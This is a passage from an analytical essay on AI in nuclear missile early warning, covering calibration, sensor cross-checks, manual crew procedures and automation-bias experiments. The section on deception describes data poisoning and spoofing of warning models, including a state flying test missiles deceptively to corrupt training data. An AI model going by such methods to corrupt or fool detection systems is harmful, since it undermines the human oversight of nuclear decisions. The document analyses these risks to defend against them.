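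An AI model may not recognize a weapon that was missing from its training examples. Hruby and Miller call it "brittle failure" when a system works well until it meets a situation outside its training and then fails badly. Rules-based software has the same weakness when no rule covers the case, and they think a model with enough data will usually cover more cases than hand-written rules. The Northrop executive said that developers would add new foreign weapons to the training examples. That takes time, and developers can only add weapons they know about, so the examples may not include a missile whose first use is in an attack.

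The error an unfamiliar object might cause depends on the model's task. A false-track filter might discard a new missile because it resembles no missile in the records, which would contribute to a missed attack. A signature matcher that must choose the nearest known type might label a harmless new rocket as a weapon. Russian radar operators made roughly the second mistake in 1995, so people can misjudge unfamiliar objects too. But the operators kept watching the track and changed their minds as it moved away from Russia. A model can also revise its classification if its designers have it reassess each track as new data arrive.

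### Confidence scores

Many proposed systems would attach a confidence score to each alert. A score is calibrated if it matches the true frequency, so that about 90 of every 100 tracks scored at 90% turn out to be real.

A common cause of poor calibration is training a model on a different mix of cases from the one it will meet in use. Developers often include extra examples of a rare event so that the model has enough to learn from. Suppose half the training tracks are real launches and the model gives a new track a score of 90%. The evidence in that track favours a real launch by 9 to 1. But in the daily data, false tracks outnumber real ones by 1,200 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 9 to 1,200, so the probability that the track is real is about 0.7%.

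Developers can correct this if they know the true mixture. They know it roughly for launches, and a few years of operation would give them enough real events to check the scores. But nobody knows how often to expect a nuclear attack, the expected frequency changes in a crisis, and there are no past attacks to compare with the scores. A stated probability of 95% can therefore be a measurement when it refers to whether a launch is real, but not when it refers to whether an attack is.

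This problem predates AI. In 1983, the Soviet computer also reported high confidence in an attack that was not happening. Training a model on more data may improve its launch scores, but it does not supply the missing examples of real attacks.

### Deception

Hruby and Miller describe two ways an adversary can try to cause errors. Data poisoning means corrupting the training examples so that the model learns something false, and developers often notice only after the model makes a mistake. Spoofing means giving a trained model an input designed to fool it. Researchers often demonstrate this by changing an image so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model misclassifies it.

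Spoofing a warning satellite would be harder than altering an image. The attacker would have to change the heat from a real rocket or create a convincing false source, and would probably need to know a lot about the model. Poisoning the training data may be easier than it sounds, because some of that data comes from an adversary's own missile tests. A state could, for example, fly its test missiles differently from how it would in war. This is speculation, and there is no public evidence that anyone has done it. Older software can also be deceived, but an engineer can inspect its fixed rules for weaknesses, while a model's weaknesses may appear only when someone finds an input that exposes them.

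A model could also remove the clues that people use to detect errors, such as the mismatched numbers on different command posts' displays in June 1980. A fusion model combines conflicting inputs into a single coherent picture, which might make corrupted data look more believable than it should. In its call, the Defense Innovation Unit asks for transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from, which would help if staff had time to read them.

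### The argument that AI would prevent false alarms

Supporters of AI in warning can reasonably reply that all this compares a flawed model with an ideal human. Operators now face thousands of false tracks a month, and the Northrop executive expects more as sensors become more sensitive. People get tired, but a model applies the same standard at all hours. When software correctly removes false tracks, operators also have fewer to mistake for an attack. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology, and they list improved confidence in warning among the opportunities.

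This is a good argument for filtering, but filtering would protect less against the most dangerous alarms. Duty officers already dismissed more than 99% of the ambiguous detections in NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983. The alarms that went further had unusual causes. A false-track filter working on satellite data would not have stopped the simulated attack of 1979 or the faulty circuit of 1980, because the false data entered the system after the sensors. It might have caught the false alarm caused by sunlight in 1983, but only if its training data had included similar reflections, and the Soviet satellites were new.

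Filtering might help indirectly by leaving operators more attention for strange cases. It might also make them more likely to believe whatever gets through, a form of automation bias. No published test shows which effect is larger in missile warning.

Agahi raises a different objection, that detecting a launch is not the same as judging a threat. Judging a threat depends on political and military context that a model may lack. In the 1980 Kuril case, for instance, the missiles were real and only their inferred target was wrong, so a better launch detector would have reported the same launches with more confidence.

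### Non-AI does not mean manual

A state can benefit from AI filtering and still keep a non-AI channel that bypasses it. That channel can include any amount of ordinary software.

| | No trained model handles the evidence | A trained model handles the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly automatic | Software raises an alert when a signal crosses a fixed threshold | A model filters the tracks and sends an alert |
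| Mostly human | An officer compares unfiltered reports from two sensors | An officer reviews a list that a model has already shortened |

Only the left-hand column counts as a non-AI channel. The officer at the bottom right works by hand, but from a list that leaves out any launch the model discarded.

An automatic non-AI channel could be fairly simple, because it would only have to confirm or contradict a report of a large attack, not identify every launch. It might, for example, count hot, fast-rising sources near known missile fields and raise an alert if there were more than ten in two minutes (both numbers are invented). This method would easily detect hundreds of missiles, but it would miss an attack with one or two, and it would probably be less sensitive to dim plumes than a trained model.

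Part of a non-AI channel may already exist. According to Sodders, the Northrop filter would go into the current system without disrupting the existing processing algorithms. If so, the complete set of tracks is available just before the filter, and engineers could copy it to a separate display. FORGE makes this harder, since SciTec claims that AI runs throughout its software and that operations have fully moved to it. A non-AI channel would then have to start from the raw satellite data, and the Space Force would have to keep older software running or write new software to process it.

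People can also be quicker than automatic systems. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a military profile of an operator in a mobile warning unit, credits her with reporting missile events faster and more accurately than an automated task every time. The profile praises her without giving the number of trials, so it proves little about operators in general, but it suggests that some crews still do the work alongside the machine.

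Someone has to trace the evidence for a warning back to the sensor, whether a person or a program does the final comparison. Cold War crews checked a warning by telephoning the radar site. If the radar's software now uses a trained model to discard harmless objects, the officer who answers can report only the objects the model kept.

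## A second sensor that works on different physics

An officer can check a satellite warning by telephoning a radar site. Warning satellites detect the heat of a burning engine, while radars detect radio waves reflected off a solid object. Few natural events mimic both signals, so a report from each is much better evidence of a missile than two reports from the same type of sensor.

*Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes dual phenomenology as an American requirement that two different sources confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States launches in retaliation. The 2011 STRATCOM instruction seems less strict. It uses dual phenomenology to grade how well the warning system covers an area, and Hayes calls dual phenomenology a long-standing practice. The passages he quotes do not prohibit a president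 from ordering a launch on satellite data alone.

### What can fool each sensor

A satellite can see a missile's plume only while the engines burn. APS (2025), a technical supplement on missile defence from the American Physical Society, puts the burn of North Korea's Hwasong-15 at about 289 seconds. If the satellite first detects the missile a minute after launch, as in Blair's timeline, it has less than four minutes to observe the plume.

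Warm land and sunlit clouds also emit or reflect infrared, so most of the processing discards data. *A Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022), a lecture by an MIT missile specialist, describes how the Defense Support Program satellites do this. The detectors produce 34 million readings a second, and the satellite sends only about 22,000 of them to the ground. Computers there subtract the background by comparing successive sweeps. They then check whether the remaining detections line up in space and time as a moving missile's would, and compare each track with those of known missiles. From this they estimate the missile's type, launch point, launch time and heading.

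A radar measures an object's direction and distance, and successive echoes show how it moves. It works whether or not the object's engines are running. The AU Space Primer gives the Pave Paws radars a range of about 3,000 nautical miles (5,600 km) for an object the size of a small car, and less for anything smaller.

| Source of a false or misleading signal | Effect on an infrared satellite | Effect on a radar |
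|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reflected off clouds | Can look like a plume | None |
| Aircraft afterburners | Can register as a hot source | Usually none, because the aircraft is below the horizon |
| Falling rocket body or satellite | No engine plume | Can look like an incoming missile |
| Echo from the moon | None | Can look like a nearer object |
| Aurora | Can add false detections | Can scatter the beam and add false echoes |
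| Research rocket, space launch or missile test | Real plume | Real object |

The aurora can disturb both sensors at once, and the beams of northern radars pass straight through it. Real launches that aren't attacks are a bigger problem. Two working sensors would both have detected the Kuril launches of 1980 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Dual phenomenology can establish that something is flying, and a radar track can predict where it will land, but neither sensor can show whether it carries a nuclear warhead or why someone launched it.

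Confirmation also has to come from a second sensor, not a second copy of the first report. American ground stations send warning messages over both a fast line and a slower one built to survive an attack. According to Hayes, software at the receiving end deletes the duplicate. The 2011 instruction also requires crews to immediately cancel a "double release", an error in which they report one missile under two track numbers.

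### How long the radar takes

A radar's beam travels in a nearly straight line, so the curve of the Earth hides a missile until it has climbed high enough. If the Earth's radius is R and the missile's altitude is h, the missile clears the horizon at a ground distance of

d = R × arccos(R/(R + h)),

with the angle in radians. For h = 1,000 km and R = 6,371 km, d is about 3,360 km. Radars can't usually search right down to the horizon, because hills and thick air interfere. If the lowest usable angle is ε, the distance becomes R × [arccos(R cos ε/(R + h)) − ε]. With an illustrative ε of 3°, the same missile comes into view at about 3,040 km.

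Converting distance into minutes requires a trajectory. *A Simulation of Minuteman Trajectories* (Baylor, 2016) plots a 4,600-nautical-mile (8,520 km) flight by an American intercontinental missile. If we ignore air resistance and the engine burn, the path that needs the least speed over that distance peaks at about 1,290 km and takes 29 minutes. The missile climbs past 1,000 km 7.6 minutes after launch, when it is 2,410 km along its route. A radar 3,360 km further along could first detect it then.

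The table compares that radar with one at the target. It also includes a hypothetical submarine launch from 2,000 km away and the 1995 rocket, using the planned flight timetable in Postol's slides.

| Flight | Position of radar | Clears the horizon | Rises to 3° | Flight time left at 3° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental, 8,520 km | 2,750 km in front of the target | 7.6 min | 8.4 min | 21 min |
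| Intercontinental, 8,520 km | At the target | 16.7 min | 18.1 min | 11 min |
| Submarine-launched, 2,000 km | At the target | 1.7 min | 2.3 min | 9 min |
| Norwegian research rocket, 1995 | Olenegorsk in Russia, about 750 km from the launch site | 0.8 min | 1.1 min | Not heading for Russia |

Moving the radar 2,750 km towards the attacker gains almost ten minutes, which is why the United States has radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain.

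The three calculated flights assume that the missile reaches full speed as soon as it leaves the ground. A real missile takes time to accelerate, which delays it by roughly half its burn time. With a burn of 289 seconds, the intercontinental missile would be delayed by about 2.4 minutes, so the forward radar would first see it about 11 minutes after launch. Postol allows another minute for radars to detect and track the objects and estimate the size of the attack. The total of about 12 minutes fits Blair's estimate that radars begin to report after ten to fifteen minutes. Neither sensor sees the missile for about six minutes between the end of the burn and the radar's first view, so operators who doubt the satellite report have nothing new to look at during that time.

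Confirmation of the submarine missile comes four to five minutes after launch, allowing one minute for the burn and another for the radar's processing. That leaves about eight minutes.

A submarine could shorten these times by firing its missiles on a lower path. *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* (Gronlund and Wright, 1992) found that such flights could be about as short as the time bombers need to escape or silo missiles need to launch. A low path also keeps the missile below the radar's horizon for longer. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) judged that the Soviet Union would keep to standard paths and would be more likely to save time by moving a few submarines closer.

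### Two satellites watching one plume

A single satellite measures the direction of a hot source but not its distance. If the satellite looks down at 45 degrees, a rocket 100 km up appears in the same place as a fire on the ground 100 km farther away. With stereo coverage, two satellites view the source from different angles, and their lines of sight cross at its true position.

Stereo coverage helps rule out some false alarms. Sunlight glinting off a cloud towards one satellite will probably miss the other, and a faulty detector affects only the satellite that carries it. Two satellites can also show that a source is climbing.

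A second satellite is still a weaker check than a radar, because both satellites look for heat and any real heat source will appear to both. They usually share a design and a ground station, where one software error can corrupt both reports. Neither satellite can detect the missile after its engines stop, while a radar provides new evidence after that point.

The 2011 instruction requires stereo coverage only for regional missile warning, where there may be no radar in range or no time to use one. A regional area's satellite coverage is rated green, the top grade, only if two satellites cover 100% of the area.

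For attacks on North America, the instruction grades infrared and radar coverage separately:

| Grade | Share of the threat area that the sensor type covers |
|---|---|
| Red | Less than 25% |
| Yellow | 25% to 74.9% |
| Green | 75% or more |

These grades are more lenient than they may seem. If infrared and radar each cover 75% of the area, both are graded green. But in the worst case, where they miss different parts, they overlap on only 75 + 75 − 100 = 50% of the area, and an attack through the other half would produce a report from only one kind of sensor. A commander relying on dual phenomenology therefore needs a map of the overlap as well as the two grades.

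### Waiting for a detonation

The United States also has sensors on GPS and other satellites that detect nuclear explosions by their combination of light, electromagnetic pulse and radiation, which few other events produce. The US Space Force (2022) still assigned missile warning and detonation detection to the same units, as parts of one system.

War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* (2018) treats these sensors as one half of a dual check, with infrared missile tracking as the other. Frank Nuño, a naval officer, and Vaughn Standley, who managed research on detonation sensors for the Department of Energy, argue that an infrared track can't show whether a missile's warhead is nuclear or conventional, but a nuclear flash at the end of the track can. They consider the chance of a false alarm extremely low, though not zero.

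The disadvantage is that confirmation comes only after a bomb has gone off. A president who waits for it gains near certainty that a nuclear attack has begun, but gives up launch under attack and must rely on submarines and whatever else survives.

However, the first explosion could come before the end of the attack. If submarine missiles arrived 10 minutes after a simultaneous launch and intercontinental missiles after 30, the detonation sensors could confirm a nuclear attack about 20 minutes before most silos were hit. This confirmation would help only if the people and communication links needed to order a response survived the first explosions.

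Nuño and Standley also warn against adding too many conditions. If several sensors must agree before the ground software issues a report, a real explosion is more likely to go unreported. They say insiders call this "the silent sensor syndrome".

### Weapons and attacks that defeat the check

Dual phenomenology works best against ballistic missiles, which have bright plumes and high, predictable paths. Other weapons give the radar much less time. At an altitude of 50 km, a gliding weapon clears the horizon only about 800 km from the radar. At 5 km per second, it would arrive less than three minutes later. A cruise missile flying at 100 metres clears the horizon at 36 km and, at 250 metres per second, also arrives in under three minutes. (The altitudes and speeds are illustrative.)

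Satellites have trouble with these weapons too. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an American airpower think tank, says current warning satellites cannot detect or track a glider after it separates from its booster, because it gives off so little infrared. Analysts dispute how great an advantage gliders have, and the satellites should still detect the booster. But the booster's path doesn't show where a manoeuvring glider will go. Cruise missiles don't even have a bright launch for satellites to detect, so a state that insisted on both sensors might get no confirmation of a cruise missile attack until the missiles arrived.

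A missile can also go around the radars. In 1967 the Soviet Union deployed a weapon that could approach the United States over Antarctica, avoiding the north-facing radars. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI 2026) says Russia's Sarmat missile revives this approach. The United States opened Pave Paws radars in the south-east and south-west in the 1980s but had closed both by 1995, according to the AU Space Primer. Satellites would probably detect a Sarmat launch. If the radars then showed nothing, officers might take this as proof of a false alarm, even though no radar covered the missile's path.

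An attacker can also blind a radar. Postol explains that X-rays from a nuclear explosion in space ionise the air 60 to 80 km up, and the ionised air absorbs radar signals. An explosion like the American Starfish test of 1962, which released 1.4 megatons at an altitude of about 400 km, could block a radar's view of the sky behind it for tens of minutes. The detonation sensors should report such an explosion, so operators would know the cause, but they could not use the radar to count missiles in that part of the sky.

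Cheaper weapons can damage radars too. Ukrainian drones attacked the Armavir site in southern Russia on 23 May 2024 and apparently damaged both radars there, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), a website run by the analyst Pavel Podvig. Drones reportedly attacked another radar, at Orsk, three days later. According to the website's August 2026 update, outsiders don't know whether the Armavir radars are working again, although its list of radars for 2026 marks them as operational. If such a radar is out of action, a false satellite alarm from the same direction could last longer because nothing would contradict it.

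### One program reading both sensors

Even when both sensors work, combining their data in one AI program can undo the check. Fusion smooths out noise and keeps the system working if a sensor fails, but Richter and Tom point out that it can also hide which sensor detected what. An officer who reads "attack, 97%" can't tell whether both sensors agree or the program is very confident in the data from one.

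The program might also use one sensor to interpret the other. For example, after a satellite reports a launch, the program might accept weaker radar echoes from that direction. This is a sensible way to find a faint missile, but it also makes the program more likely to count a stray echo as confirmation of a false satellite alarm.

A direct feed from the radar to the operators, like the Pave Paws feeds of 1980, would avoid this. A modern version could have four parts, none of which needs a trained model:

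1. The radar site copies its data after the receiver has turned echoes into positions, but before any AI sorts them.
2. An ordinary program joins the positions into tracks and calculates the orbit of each object.
3. A fixed rule counts the objects whose orbits pass deep inside the Earth.
4. A separate line carries the count and the tracks to a separate screen, with the name of the radar and the time.

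The rule works because any unpowered object above the atmosphere follows an ellipse around the Earth's centre. A satellite's ellipse stays above the ground, and a falling rocket body's has its low point near the surface. The 8,520 km missile's ellipse would reach about 3,700 km below the surface if the ground were not in the way. Once the radar had a good track, a threshold of 500 km underground (an invented number) would easily separate the missile from the other two, and an engineer could check the calculation by hand. The rule would miss a weapon travelling at close to orbital speed, such as the Soviet one of 1967, so operators should also be able to see the excluded tracks.

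If the feed runs alongside the fused picture, it delivers the radar's evidence as soon as the radar produces it. The remaining delay is the time operators take to compare two screens. If the line failed, operators could fall back on the telephone, since the 2011 instruction still has sensor crews read out event data in a set format when data lines or the main computers are down. The satellites would need a similar feed, because a clean radar report doesn't show what an AI filter has removed from the infrared data.

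### China and Russia

China has the equipment for dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom cite the Pentagon's 2025 assessment that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to detect intercontinental missiles, so that it could retaliate before the first warheads explode. They still conclude that China "likely lacks" the safeguard.

Their evidence comes mainly from technical and military writing. Several studies by researchers linked to the Chinese military use machine learning to combine data from different sensors into one identification. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found more concern about missed attacks than about false alarms, the reverse of the American pattern. An official publication praised the head of a Rocket Force research office for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Chinese researchers who discuss false alarms mostly propose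 better signal processing and rarely propose new rules for decision makers.

This evidence is suggestive, but research papers don't reliably show what a duty officer must do before reporting an attack. American companies also build fusion software, yet American crews still compare sensors. A secretive military might have a strict rule and never publish it. Richter and Tom acknowledge that they can't judge with high confidence and that fusing data doesn't rule out a separate confirmation requirement. They would change their view if they found, for example, that fused results were only advisory or that each type of sensor had its own assessment.

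Russia's problem is closer to the opposite, because Russia says a launch decision requires confirmation from several systems but has often been short of satellites. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes a Soviet system that, like the American one, combined radars and satellites. In February 2015, the *Blog archive* of Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces recorded that Russia had lost all its warning satellites. Russia launched the first of a new type, called Tundra, that November. For at least nine months, Russian crews could not have compared a radar track with a satellite report.

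The current state of the satellites is uncertain. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) counted three in operation that March. In December, Podvig wrote in *Russian Nuclear Forces* that he thought only one still worked, because the others were no longer making their usual orbit corrections. Days later he partly withdrew the claim, after other observers pointed out that four satellites were shifting westward together, which looked like a planned manoeuvre, and that their radio signals seemed normal (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2026). Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning* page now lists four as possibly operational. It estimates that four can watch all likely launch areas continuously, but that reliable detection would probably take ten.

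Specialists also disagree about what the satellites can see. Older Soviet satellites in similar orbits watched the edge of the Earth, so that missiles appeared against dark space instead of bright clouds. Postol argued in 2022 that because Tundra satellites use the same kind of orbit, they still work this way. Podvig believes they can look straight down. Postol's inference is weak because an orbit alone doesn't determine what a sensor can do, but Podvig's view also rests on indirect evidence.

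If the satellites fail or miss a launch, Russia must rely on its radars alone, with no second sensor to check them against. Postol estimates that the radars would give Russian leaders seven to eight minutes' notice of a missile launched from an American submarine.

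## Manual procedures and whether people check the machine independently

If a second sensor is unavailable, or the same program has processed the data from both sensors, the crew may be the last check inside the warning system. The 2011 STRATCOM instruction explains how crews report launches when their computers fail and how they withdraw mistaken warnings. It is less useful for judging whether people will dispute a computer that seems to be working. The best evidence on that comes from experiments, most of them in settings very different from missile warning.

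### Reporting by voice

The instruction covers two warning systems. The Theater Event System warns commanders and allies of regional missiles, and the other warns national leaders of an attack on North America. The two share satellites and a ground station, but most of the manual procedures that Hayes quotes apply only to theatre warning. STRATCOM may have changed those procedures since 2011.

When a theatre unit detects a launch, it opens a voice conference called First Detect First Report. The operator gives the unit's call sign, tells everyone to stand by for a missile launch report, says whether there is one launch or several, and names the nearest country. In an exercise, the operator first says "exercise" three times. After the report, the operator polls the listeners. If someone doesn't answer, the operator says "Nothing heard", continues down the list, and normally tries to reach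 that person on another line.

Staff at the Missile Warning Center hear the report at the same time as the commands in the region and work out whether the launch is real. They read out a summary that gives the worst case and identifies any data they know to be false, then poll the most important recipients again. The poll establishes who heard the warning, not whether it is true. According to the instruction, callers should expect some users not to answer during a real event because they may have more urgent things to do.

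A theatre unit that releases a false report must cancel it immediately, by data message and voice. If a fault keeps producing false data, the unit can shut down its own outgoing links. This gives a small crew close to the data a quick, recognised way to withdraw a warning. But someone has to notice the error first, and by then others may have acted on the report.

In peacetime, theatre operators must also take two separate actions to release a warning message, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. This requirement differs from the two-person rule, under which two people must agree. If an operator pressed the button by accident once in 1,000 times (an invented figure), two unrelated slips in a row would happen once in a million. The procedure guards against accidental release, but it doesn't stop an operator who believes a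 false display, because that operator will press the button twice on purpose.

For strategic warning, the instruction covers a catastrophic failure of both main processing sites. Crews would then follow release rules, missile categories and voice-reporting deadlines that STRATCOM set in advance, though the public version leaves out how this would work. The precaution is reasonable given that, according to Hayes, two burst water pipes at STRATCOM's headquarters, in December 2010 and January 2011, knocked out systems and displaced staff for several days.

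Hayes also describes "walkers", who he infers from a redacted document are probably officers or sergeants moving between consoles to collect information and clear up discrepancies. The word has had another meaning in missile warning, as in Project Fast Walker, which Hayes says used satellite data on Soviet bombers. If his inference is right, walkers could be a valuable check, because they would see several screens while each operator sees one.

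| Procedure | Theatre warning | Strategic warning |
|---|---|---|
| Voice conference that polls recipients | Yes | The quoted passages describe other conferences, without a script |
| Two-action release | Yes, in peacetime; one action at the site commander's discretion in a crisis | Not in the quoted passages |
| Cancellation of a false report by data and voice | Yes | Not in the quoted passages |
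| Event data read out by sensor crews | Yes | Yes |
| Backup rules for losing both main processing sites | Not in the quoted passages | Yes, with details redacted |
| Walkers | Uncertain | Uncertain |

All these procedures predate the AI now being added to the system, but none of them is necessarily independent of it, because an operator may be reading out tracks that a model selected.

### When people see the AI's answer first

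Whether an officer's agreement with an AI's verdict is a separate check depends on what the officer would have concluded without seeing the verdict.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford's Hoover Institution, doubts that human review is enough. She told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident while seeing less of the source.

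Psychologists call the pull of an early piece of information anchoring, and they can measure it. If a person's first estimate is I, the advice is A and the final estimate is F, the weight of advice is

(F − I)/(A − I).

The weight a person gives to advice ranges from 0, if they ignore it, to 1, if they adopt it completely. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report in *Stuck on Suggestions*, citing earlier research, that people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, meaning they move about 30% of the way towards it. In one study, family doctors using an AI to assess cancer risk gave its advice a weight of about 0.54.

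Suppose an officer looking only at the sensor data would put the chance of an attack at 20%, but a model says 95%. With a weight of 0.54, the officer ends up at about 60%. The commander then hears two reports that both favour an attack, although the officer's own reading of the evidence pointed the other way. The commander has counted the model's opinion twice. (The percentages for the attack are invented.)

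Rosbach and colleagues tested anchoring on 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. They did half the images in each round under time pressure. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common. The AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own earlier one. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI.

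### Two experiments on identifying aircraft

The closest military evidence comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. In a simple recognition task, participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with seven or ten seconds per aircraft.

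In most rounds, participants then received advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing. Overall, participants changed 23% of their answers.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how knowledge of AI affected switching. In their model, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Their explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and more knowledge corrects this. But switching doesn't always indicate overconfidence, since someone who switches after good advice has used the AI well.

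A follow-up experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), separated good advice from bad. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages are lower than they should be because the totals seem to include trials where the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

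They also reported that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which they called algorithm aversion. This number is hard to interpret because it seems to include everyone who received correct advice and kept their first answer, even people whose first answer was already correct.

The practice scores allow a very rough correction. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. If first answers in the real rounds were about as accurate, and half the advice was correct, cadets rejected correct advice roughly half the time when their first answer was wrong, and the public about four-fifths of the time. On the same assumptions, wrong advice led cadets to abandon about a tenth of their correct answers and the public about a third. The cadets may therefore have been better at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice.

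Military training might explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit, knew more about AI than the public did, and took the survey three years later, when AI tools were much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues controlled for AI background and practice scores but acknowledge that the cause remains unproven.

Neither experiment tested real warning crews. Participants classified pictures alone, with seconds rather than minutes to decide and no consequences for a mistake. The experiments also tested only whether people accept wrong advice. They could not test whether people miss something that the AI failed to mention, which is the more relevant error if a filter has discarded a real missile.

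Real crews might do worse than the participants in these experiments. The experimental AI was wrong about half the time, whereas a good missile filter would almost always be right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate. Participants also gave their own answer before seeing any advice, which probably made them harder to sway.

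Research on automation bias also suggests that real crews would do better. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew little about. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none. Missile-warning operators are experts with strong reasons to care, so the cadets' 8% is a better starting guess for them than the public's 18%, though it could be too high or too low.

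### Recording a judgement before the AI's

One simple way to protect an officer's judgement is to record it before the officer sees the AI's. This design choice also has the most direct evidence, including measurements of how long it takes.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 316 members of the public chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying written rules to a list of symptoms. A best answer scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI's advice averaged 0.70. Half the participants worked against a visible countdown.

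| Condition | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Share of wrong or inferior AI advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countdown, no AI | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| No countdown, AI shown first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No countdown, own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Countdown, no AI | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Countdown, AI shown first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Countdown, own answer first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Under time pressure, answering first took 14 seconds longer, an increase of about a third. It reduced acceptance of the AI's bad advice from 59% to 44%, but average scores hardly changed.

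Answering before seeing the AI's advice mainly helped people who relied heavily on the AI. In a group given a mix of formats, those people scored 55% on hard puzzles under time pressure when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The others did about as well either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. Since people's reliance on the AI stayed fairly stable during the experiment, a commander might be able to identify the operators who most need the slower procedure of answering first.

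Experts don't necessarily take longer when they record their own judgment before seeing the machine's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first. Both groups averaged just over three minutes an image. With so few participants and such variable times, the experiment could easily have missed a modest delay.

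The radiologists who judged first were less influenced by the AI. They changed their minds in only 5% of the cases where they and the AI differed, although the AI alone was more accurate than either group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion in those cases. In a hospital, this independence may not be worth the lost accuracy. It is more useful in a warning system, provided the commander receives the officer's first judgement and the AI's assessment separately. The procedure should also refer every disagreement to another person, because the officer may not ask for a second opinion.

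A warning system might undo the benefit of recording an officer's judgement first if it then displayed an argument against that judgement. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, then saw an explanation of why its answer was better than theirs. They accepted the AI's mistakes about as often as people who had seen an ordinary explanation from the start.

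An independent human check need not delay the warning. The system could send the AI's alert to the command centre immediately but hide it from one officer until that officer has recorded a judgement. The commander would then have the AI's assessment at the usual time and the officer's independent one a little later.

### Data, crews and the right to disagree

An officer needs independent evidence to form an independent judgement. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after advice when they had less time or a poorer view of the aircraft. In missile warning, the equivalent of a clear view is a direct feed of unfiltered sensor data, like the feeds that showed NORAD's displays were false in 1979 and 1980.

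The data also has to be easy to reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If confirming an alert takes one click and opening the radar tracks takes six, some operators will skip the tracks, especially at the end of a night shift.

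A separate crew would be more independent than a crew working with a hidden verdict, because its members would never see the AI's output during an alarm. They would watch the sensor data, send their judgement over their own line, and only then speak to the main crew. Both crews would work at the same time, so the extra delay would mainly be the time needed to compare results. The instruction already provides for two satellite ground sites that can run in parallel, with only one in charge. The second could in principle run without trained models.

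None of the experiments described here tested such a crew, so most of the evidence for one comes from the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when officers at different posts compared what they saw. A crew would also be expensive, because filling one post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people working 35 hours each, and a crew of three would need about 15. Two crews with the same training and fears could still make the same mistake.

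An officer who doubts the AI needs the authority to act on that doubt. Petrov reported a false alarm on his own judgement, but a procedure shouldn't depend on finding someone like him. The wording of the theatre rules, however, gives operators a reason to release a doubtful warning, because a missile they fail to report counts as a "mission failure", while a report of a missile that does not exist is a "false report" for the unit to cancel.

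Organisations can also teach people to defer to machines. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air-defence units killed three people after the automated system misidentified aircraft. The units' established practice was to leave the system on its automated settings. Telling those crews to think critically would have helped little if their standing procedure was to rely on the system.

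A reasonable rule would let any officer on the non-AI channel attach a dissent to a warning without asking permission and without blocking the warning. This protects against a false alarm, because the commander learns that someone who looked at the sensors disagrees. It also limits the harm from a mistaken dissent, since the commander still receives the warning.

### Skill loss and drills

People who stop doing a task get worse at it. If a model sorts every track for several years, new operators may never learn to recognise a doubtful one, and experienced operators will have fewer chances to practise. The manual channel would still exist, but it would be slower and less accurate than its designers assumed.

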